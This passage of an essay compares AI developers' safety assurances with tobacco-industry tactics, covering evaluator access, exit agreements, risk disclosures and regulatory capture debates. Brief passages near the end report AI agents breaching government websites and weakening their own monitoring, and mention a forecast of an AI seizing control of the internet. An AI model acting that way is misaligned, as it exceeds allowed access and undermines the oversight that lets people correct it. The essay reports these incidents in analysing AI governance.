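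The February report had also relied on a survey of how employees used the models. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and Anthropic's framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Keeping a reassuring rating after the tests behind it stop working resembles a shifting standard. But Anthropic admitted that it was less sure, and METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk was low, so the rating may well have been right.

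A company can also change what it promised to do about bad results. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a statement calling the company unsafe, cited this against it. The change makes Anthropic's other thresholds less reassuring, although it does not mean the company had changed its view of the evidence.

### Employees and outside critics

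In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

The secrecy made the terms worse, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because a contract required it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to the shares, and that the company had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI released most former employees from the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

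Anthropic admitted that July that it had put clauses barring criticism of the company in some severance agreements. It said it had stopped doing so and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Such clauses are common and rarely make people suspect an ordinary business of hiding something, but they matter more at companies whose employees may be the only people who know about a danger.

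OpenAI's conduct towards outside groups is harder to judge. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. One was Encode, a small group that had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. A sheriff's deputy served its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California law that Encode was then supporting.

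OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. That was a legitimate question in a lawsuit against Musk, but messages about a state safety law had little obvious connection to it, and OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without requesting them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

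The targets were also campaigners, not scientists who had measured a harm, so the subpoenas are weaker evidence about OpenAI's products than the attacks on Hirayama were about cigarettes. A closer parallel is the lawsuit by X, Musk's social media company, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X said the group had collected data improperly and cost it advertising. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. X merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, the next year.

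### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can make an assurance more believable, depending on what they may see, what they may publish and who pays them. Anthropic announced its terms for six METR staff on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared the staff to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

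| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Veto over reports | None | None announced; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Delay | No right to delay announced | OpenAI may ask for one |
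| Payment | None for METR's August to October assessment, apart from free use of the models | No known common rule |

On paper, Anthropic gives METR wider access, while OpenAI has given access to more organisations. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Several evaluators could check one another's work, but only if their agreed scopes overlap.

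Both companies' terms are much better than those of the Asbestosis Research Council, whose member companies had to approve every paper. But Anthropic's "narrow" redactions still need testing. METR did its autumn assessment under earlier terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The next few reports should show whether Anthropic redacts less of the evidence under the new terms.

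METR's right to say whether its findings depend on redacted material may be the most useful safeguard. If METR had been unable to mention the redactions, readers in November would have assumed they were seeing its best evidence.

METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger worry than payment. A company can influence an assessor without paying it if the company decides whether to let the assessor back in next year. It can also choose assessors whose methods tend to produce reassuring results, as in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or turn them away.

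METR's record eases this worry somewhat. METR (2026) found in March that the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was generally represented clearly. In May it rejected the reasoning in another report, and in November it said that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. METR's endorsements carry more weight because it sometimes refuses to give them. But METR warned in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them, so good access still depends partly on the company's honesty.

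### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure how AI companies influence regulation. They listed 27 methods, based partly on the history of tobacco, oil and drug companies. The methods ranged from lobbying and bribery to paying for research and playing down risks. They counted 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles.

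Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built up in their own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same methods for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

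A perfect match is hard to achieve with so many methods to choose from. Complete disagreement on a third of the articles is more worrying, because another team might have reached a quite different total. The choice of articles also made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports.

The 249 instances therefore do not measure how often companies behave this way. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. Several of their categories also cover behaviour that could be sincere, such as a government repeating an industry's argument because it finds the argument convincing. The narrative they found most often, that regulation stifles innovation, is sometimes true.

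The study has no comparison with ordinary industries either. Makers of lifts and breakfast cereals also lobby, sponsor events and complain about red tape, but nobody has applied the same 27 labels to news about them. The study's funders include foundations that support work on holding technology companies to account. That is a reason to check its labels, but the disagreement between its readers, which the researchers reported themselves, matters more. The list can still help investigators decide where to look.

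### How strong the evidence is

The last column of the table rates how strong the evidence is that each sign is present in AI and technology companies. It does not rate how dangerous their products are or how worrying the sign is. There is little to report on research commissioned for court, because most lawsuits over harm from AI products are recent.

| Sign | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it, or the company's reply | Strength |
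|---|---|---|---|
| Company funding | Abdalla and Abdalla's faculty figures; ties in social media research; OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath | Ethics researchers were no more likely to have company money than other AI researchers | Strong |
| Control over what outsiders publish | Anthropic and OpenAI both state a right to redact | METR published unwelcome conclusions and disclosed the redactions | Strong |
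| Pressure on critics | OpenAI's exit agreements; its subpoenas to nonprofits | OpenAI withdrew the agreements and says the subpoenas were about Musk | Strong for the agreements, moderate for the subpoenas |
| Withholding unfavourable results | Meta's leaked research; the wording of Anthropic's August report | Meta cites privacy; Anthropic and OpenAI have published many adverse findings | Moderate for Meta, weak to moderate for AI models |
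| A shifting standard of proof | Anthropic kept a "low" rating after its best tests stopped being informative | Anthropic admitted lower confidence, and METR agreed that the risk was low | Weak |
| Research commissioned for court | Hardly any so far | Few cases have reached the stage where it would appear | Very weak |

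## Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

The cigarette companies maintained for more than forty years that nobody had proved their product harmful, whereas several AI developers say publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of a model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues the goals people intend, might be beyond human control.

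Some critics think this changes little. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that we have no reason to expect AI companies to differ from tobacco companies, and that they are probably knowingly misleading the public. She is right that AI companies fund many of the academics who study them. But the cases differ in that no cigarette maker asked Congress in 1954 for a law that could stop it from making cigarettes.

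### Explanations from self-interest

A company might still profit from calling its product dangerous. The warnings may work as advertising, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could presumably also do useful work for a business. The journalist Brian Merchant writes that the extinction story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit" (Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*). He recalls that John McCarthy said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money for a summer study in 1956. Talk of enormous power may well attract investors and ambitious staff. But warning of extinction is an odd way to win ordinary customers, and the companies can show off their models' abilities without it.

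Another explanation for the companies' warnings is distraction. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer work. Others suspect the companies of wanting to draw attention away from plagiarism or water use. However, the tobacco industry's distraction research pointed to causes of disease other than cigarettes, such as stress and damp housing. Warnings of extinction point to the companies' own product, and they have brought more demands for regulation. Distraction is a more plausible explanation for a company facing large copyright claims, which may prefer to discuss a distant danger than those claims.

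The most popular explanation is that the companies want rules that exclude their rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. He argues that compliance is a fixed cost. If it came to $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

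The arithmetic is sound for a rule that covers every developer, but it matters much less for a law like California's SB 53. That law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and even the smallest of them would spend less than 4%. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A rule would have to cover small developers to reach those models, and Sacks's objection would then apply.

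Rules can concentrate an industry even when everyone who proposed them was sincere. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. People can check this claim about consequences against the text of a bill without knowing anyone's motives.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all these explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that independent experts are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

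For the views of independent experts, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Some of these academics probably had industry money, since it was common among the AI professors whom Abdalla and Abdalla studied. Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer such a survey. Still, neither problem makes it likely that the companies invented the fear.

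Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions. But Hinton left to speak about the danger, which makes his warning more credible. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. One case proves little, and LeCun dismissed the danger long before he founded the company.

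Amodei was worried about AI long before 2026, so he did not invent his fears to sell shares that year. A 62-page record survives of a conversation in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which he discussed the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley's account is less favorable to Brockman, who he says kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman has now signed a call for shared limits and may have changed his mind, but he can't claim to have held this view all along.

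The claim that a plot would be foolish also has some support. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers regard the AI leaders as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September, Congress had passed no new law. The warnings have not worked well as lobbying, though people sometimes try strategies that fail.

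Alexander makes a good case that Amodei's fear, at least, is sincere. But sincerity does not rule out industrial selection, since investors can back honest people whose views already suit them. Someone who believes that powerful AI is coming and that careful people should build it first is more likely than most to start an AI company and find investors for it.

Sincerity does not make a warning true. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to believe it. Alexander's evidence partly supports Karpf. Suppose that an executive who has feared superintelligence since 2013 would publish a warning 95% of the time if the danger is real, and 80% of the time if it is not. The warning is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise a reader's estimate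 that the danger is real from 50% to 54%. The long record that clears Amodei of plotting also makes his warning less informative, because he would probably have given it even if the danger were not real. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings deserve more weight because they became public campaigners only in 2023, after decades of building the technology.

### General warnings and specific assurances

A company can warn about AI in general while reassuring people about its own models. Readers therefore have to apply the signs to each statement separately, because a company's frank essay about the industry does not make its test results more reliable.

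Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows how mixed such statements can be. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that risk factors took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

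The length of a company's risk disclosures is poor evidence of its candour. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the risk sections of several technology companies. Anthropic's was the longest, at 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. The second longest, at 50,400, belonged to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that hardly anyone regards as a threat to humanity. Shareholders can sue a company over risks it failed to disclose, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list them all.

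The wording is more informative. Anthropic raised the possibility of a serious incident involving any advanced AI "even if our own models do not cause such harm". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound as normal as possible. He also concluded that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Amodei wants a law to slow this down by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

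A published warning can also protect the company that gives it. Historians hired by the cigarette companies told juries that Americans had always known smoking was dangerous. An AI developer that has described its fears for years could one day argue in court that the public knew the risks. Legal protection is a more plausible motive than advertising for the warnings in a prospectus.

Anthropic's handling of its incidents shows the difference between the two kinds of statement most clearly. Amodei published his first essay on September 12. At a gathering with Trump on September 29, he did not disclose safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published an account the next evening, a Friday. One official told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". The company says it briefed the White House and the affected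 agencies once it had finished its reviews. Establishing the facts first is reasonable, but Amodei could have said on September 29 that a review was under way.

| Anthropic's statement | Subject | Does it reassure? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essays, September and November | The whole industry | No | Whether the proposed rules favour large developers |
| Prospectus, October | Its own technology and much else | Hardly, though the tone is mild | Whether it contains any fact that was not already public |
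| Risk report, August | Its own models | Yes, it rates a main risk "low" | Who ran the tests, and what readers cannot see |
| Reply about the government websites | Its own incidents | Yes | When the company first knew |

### Opposite complaints about Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* said Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, had weakened its safety pledges and had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

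Sacks also thinks Anthropic wants self-serving rules, but he objects that they would be too demanding for smaller companies. The center objects that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Each critic may be right about a different proposal, so criticism from both sides does not show that Anthropic has got the balance about right.

The center's reading fits the bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have overridden some state laws and defined a catastrophe as an event causing at least 50 deaths. Anthropic replies that it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are rigorous, and California and other states already use similar death thresholds. Sacks's reading fits the November plan better, because a company that wanted only weak rules would be unlikely to offer the government the power to block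 its training runs.

Two of the signatories' charges are easy to check. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the prospectus supports the charge about self-improvement, if Mowshowitz has read it correctly. Whether the company is "safe" depends mostly on what its models do and how well it controls them, and signatures can't settle that. The signatories also disagree about the danger, and one of them, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, has argued that AI may not be so dangerous.

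Sacks proposes that the companies slow down voluntarily, with product liability as the check on them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Slowing down voluntarily is a fair test of sincerity, which Anthropic passes only in part. It has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will not adopt most of its plan for slowing down unless its rivals do too. Product liability has a poor record with harms that develop slowly. The cigarette companies' major settlements came in 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement.

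### Future systems and private evidence

The most serious assurances and warnings about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can count any deaths from them the way Doll counted lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers. In its prospectus, Anthropic could describe extreme harms only as possibilities.

Barnes and Bero's way of judging industry reviews fails here too. The question of catastrophic risk from AI is not settled, so no one can calculate how often paid experts have been wrong about it. Shorter-term forecasts can help. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a large group of agents and seize control of the internet. People should be able to judge that forecast by September 2027, although a claim about what AI might be able to do leaves room for argument.

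AI models also change much faster than cigarettes did. A 1960 cigarette was similar enough to a 1940 one for old data to be useful. Developers replace AI models within months, so an assurance about one model may be weak evidence about the next, and a critic's finding can go out of date just as quickly.

Outsiders also have a harder time gathering evidence about AI than they did about tobacco and asbestos. Wynder could buy cigarettes and paint their tar on mice, and Selikoff could get the names of insulation workers from their union. Researchers can test released AI models, but only the developer and the people it gives access can test unreleased ones. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders cannot check this. They know that unreleased Claude models found a new way to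 attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards only because Anthropic disclosed it.

By the late 1950s, independent scientists had published enough evidence to refute the cigarette companies without seeing any internal memos. Nobody could refute a developer's claims about an unreleased model without inside access. A lack of independent evidence against such a model is therefore much less reassuring than it would have been for cigarettes. Even METR, which works inside Anthropic, had to leave out much of what it saw.

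### Insiders who speak out

Employees of AI developers speak publicly far more than tobacco employees did. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of them backed an effort to pace AI development. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called its work "gambling with our lives". Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. According to Bode, though, Coxon had worked there for only four months. Start-up employees usually earn their shares over several years, so he may mostly have given up future income, which is still a real sacrifice.

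This openness makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose 100 employees know of a hidden danger and each has a 5% chance of revealing it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If about 100 people know of a danger, and a contract or the fear of losing shares cuts each person's chance of revealing it to 0.1%, the chance that any of them reveals it falls to about 10%. This is why OpenAI's old exit agreements mattered so much. Without such pressure, insiders' silence about a particular danger is mild evidence that it does not exist. The evidence is weaker if only five people would know, as may happen with an unreleased model.

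However, most of what insiders have said is opinion about future systems, and it remains opinion even when they have left the company. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, so it would have employees who are worried even if its models were harmless.

Outsiders find it hard to understand why people who believe AI is dangerous keep building it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that a natural reaction is "is this some kind of death cult?" SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that employees who think their company is reckless should quit and tell the public why. Scott Alexander opposes it and wants to leave room for a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer before they release it.

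That plan shows that an employee can stay and still be sincere. Buterin replies that in practice it is the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race, and he has a point, because "we must get there before someone worse" could justify almost any speed. A company that relies on this argument should say in advance how large a lead would be enough and what it would stop doing once it had that lead, just as a doubter should say what evidence would be enough.

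### The interests of those who warn

People who warn about AI have interests too. A campaign group that raises money to prevent a catastrophe would lose donors if people stopped expecting one. Its funders also tend to choose people who are already worried, which is industrial selection in the other direction. If such a group would call advanced AI dangerous almost regardless of the evidence, its opinion deserves as little weight as a tobacco consultant's, though its data and arguments may still be good.

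An investor in an AI developer can also have ties to its critics. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, had earlier co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute's chair and its president both signed the statement against Anthropic.

Several other signatories had something to gain. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. Meetali Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, helps people sue AI companies. The published list gives their jobs, so a careful reader can work out most of these interests.

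The statement does not mention a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed six days earlier to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing certain advanced AI systems (Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026)). One plaintiff was the Heat Initiative, whose co-founder and former head, Sarah Gardner, signed the statement. If the case survives, discovery may give access to some of the developers' files, which would be more useful than either side's opinions.

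Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who compared calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with tobacco industry tactics in a 2025 paper, also signed the statement. Signing it doesn't affect the quality of their paper, but readers should know that they have taken a side.

Claimants' lawyers have a direct financial interest. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick discloses that he represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright cases against AI companies. He also criticises science-fiction accounts of AI catastrophe as unhelpful, although frightening stories about the companies might help his clients. Both the disclosure and the criticism make him more credible. Claimants' lawyers paid for published research in the Zofran and Zantac cases, but so far they have not funded much on AI.

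People who attack those warning about AI have interests too. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he found that much of the material came from accounts tied to the White House, the industry and its political groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He acknowledges that some frequent posters had no known industry ties and that the safety groups are also well funded.

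Johnston also signed the statement against Anthropic, so he is not neutral. More seriously, he looked for accounts spreading one message. A similar search for posts supporting AI safety would probably also have found many paid campaigners. His figures show that industry money was involved in the backlash, but they can't show whether the backlash was more organised than the campaign it opposed.

### Optimists without industry pay

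Some people who doubt the danger have no obvious reason to please the industry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the world only as fast as firms, hospitals and courts adopt it, a process that took decades with electricity. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power over the world, and expect organisations to keep people in charge because unreliable systems are bad for business. They would rather prepare for accidents and misuse than restrict who may build advanced models, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies.

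A determined critic could find incentives here too. Kapoor once worked at Facebook, which would count as a company tie on Abdalla and Abdalla's broadest measure. He and Narayanan also wrote a successful book about exaggerated claims for AI, so they have a reputation as sceptics to protect. But their argument does not depend on private tests or unpublished results, so readers can check the reasoning themselves.

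Pinker's arguments should be treated the same way. After Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker declined and explained in writing why AI might not be so dangerous. In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Whether or not that is fair, it doesn't affect whether Pinker's arguments are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest where AI is adopted quickly. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but an AI developer can use its own model for research as soon as it works. If most of the acceleration happens inside the companies, slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection. AI systems have also become much more capable since 2025. Buterin contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could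 reply that proving a theorem gives a system no power over anything. The incidents in which AI agents breached government websites or weakened their own monitoring are harder for them to explain, because they expected companies to keep such systems under control.
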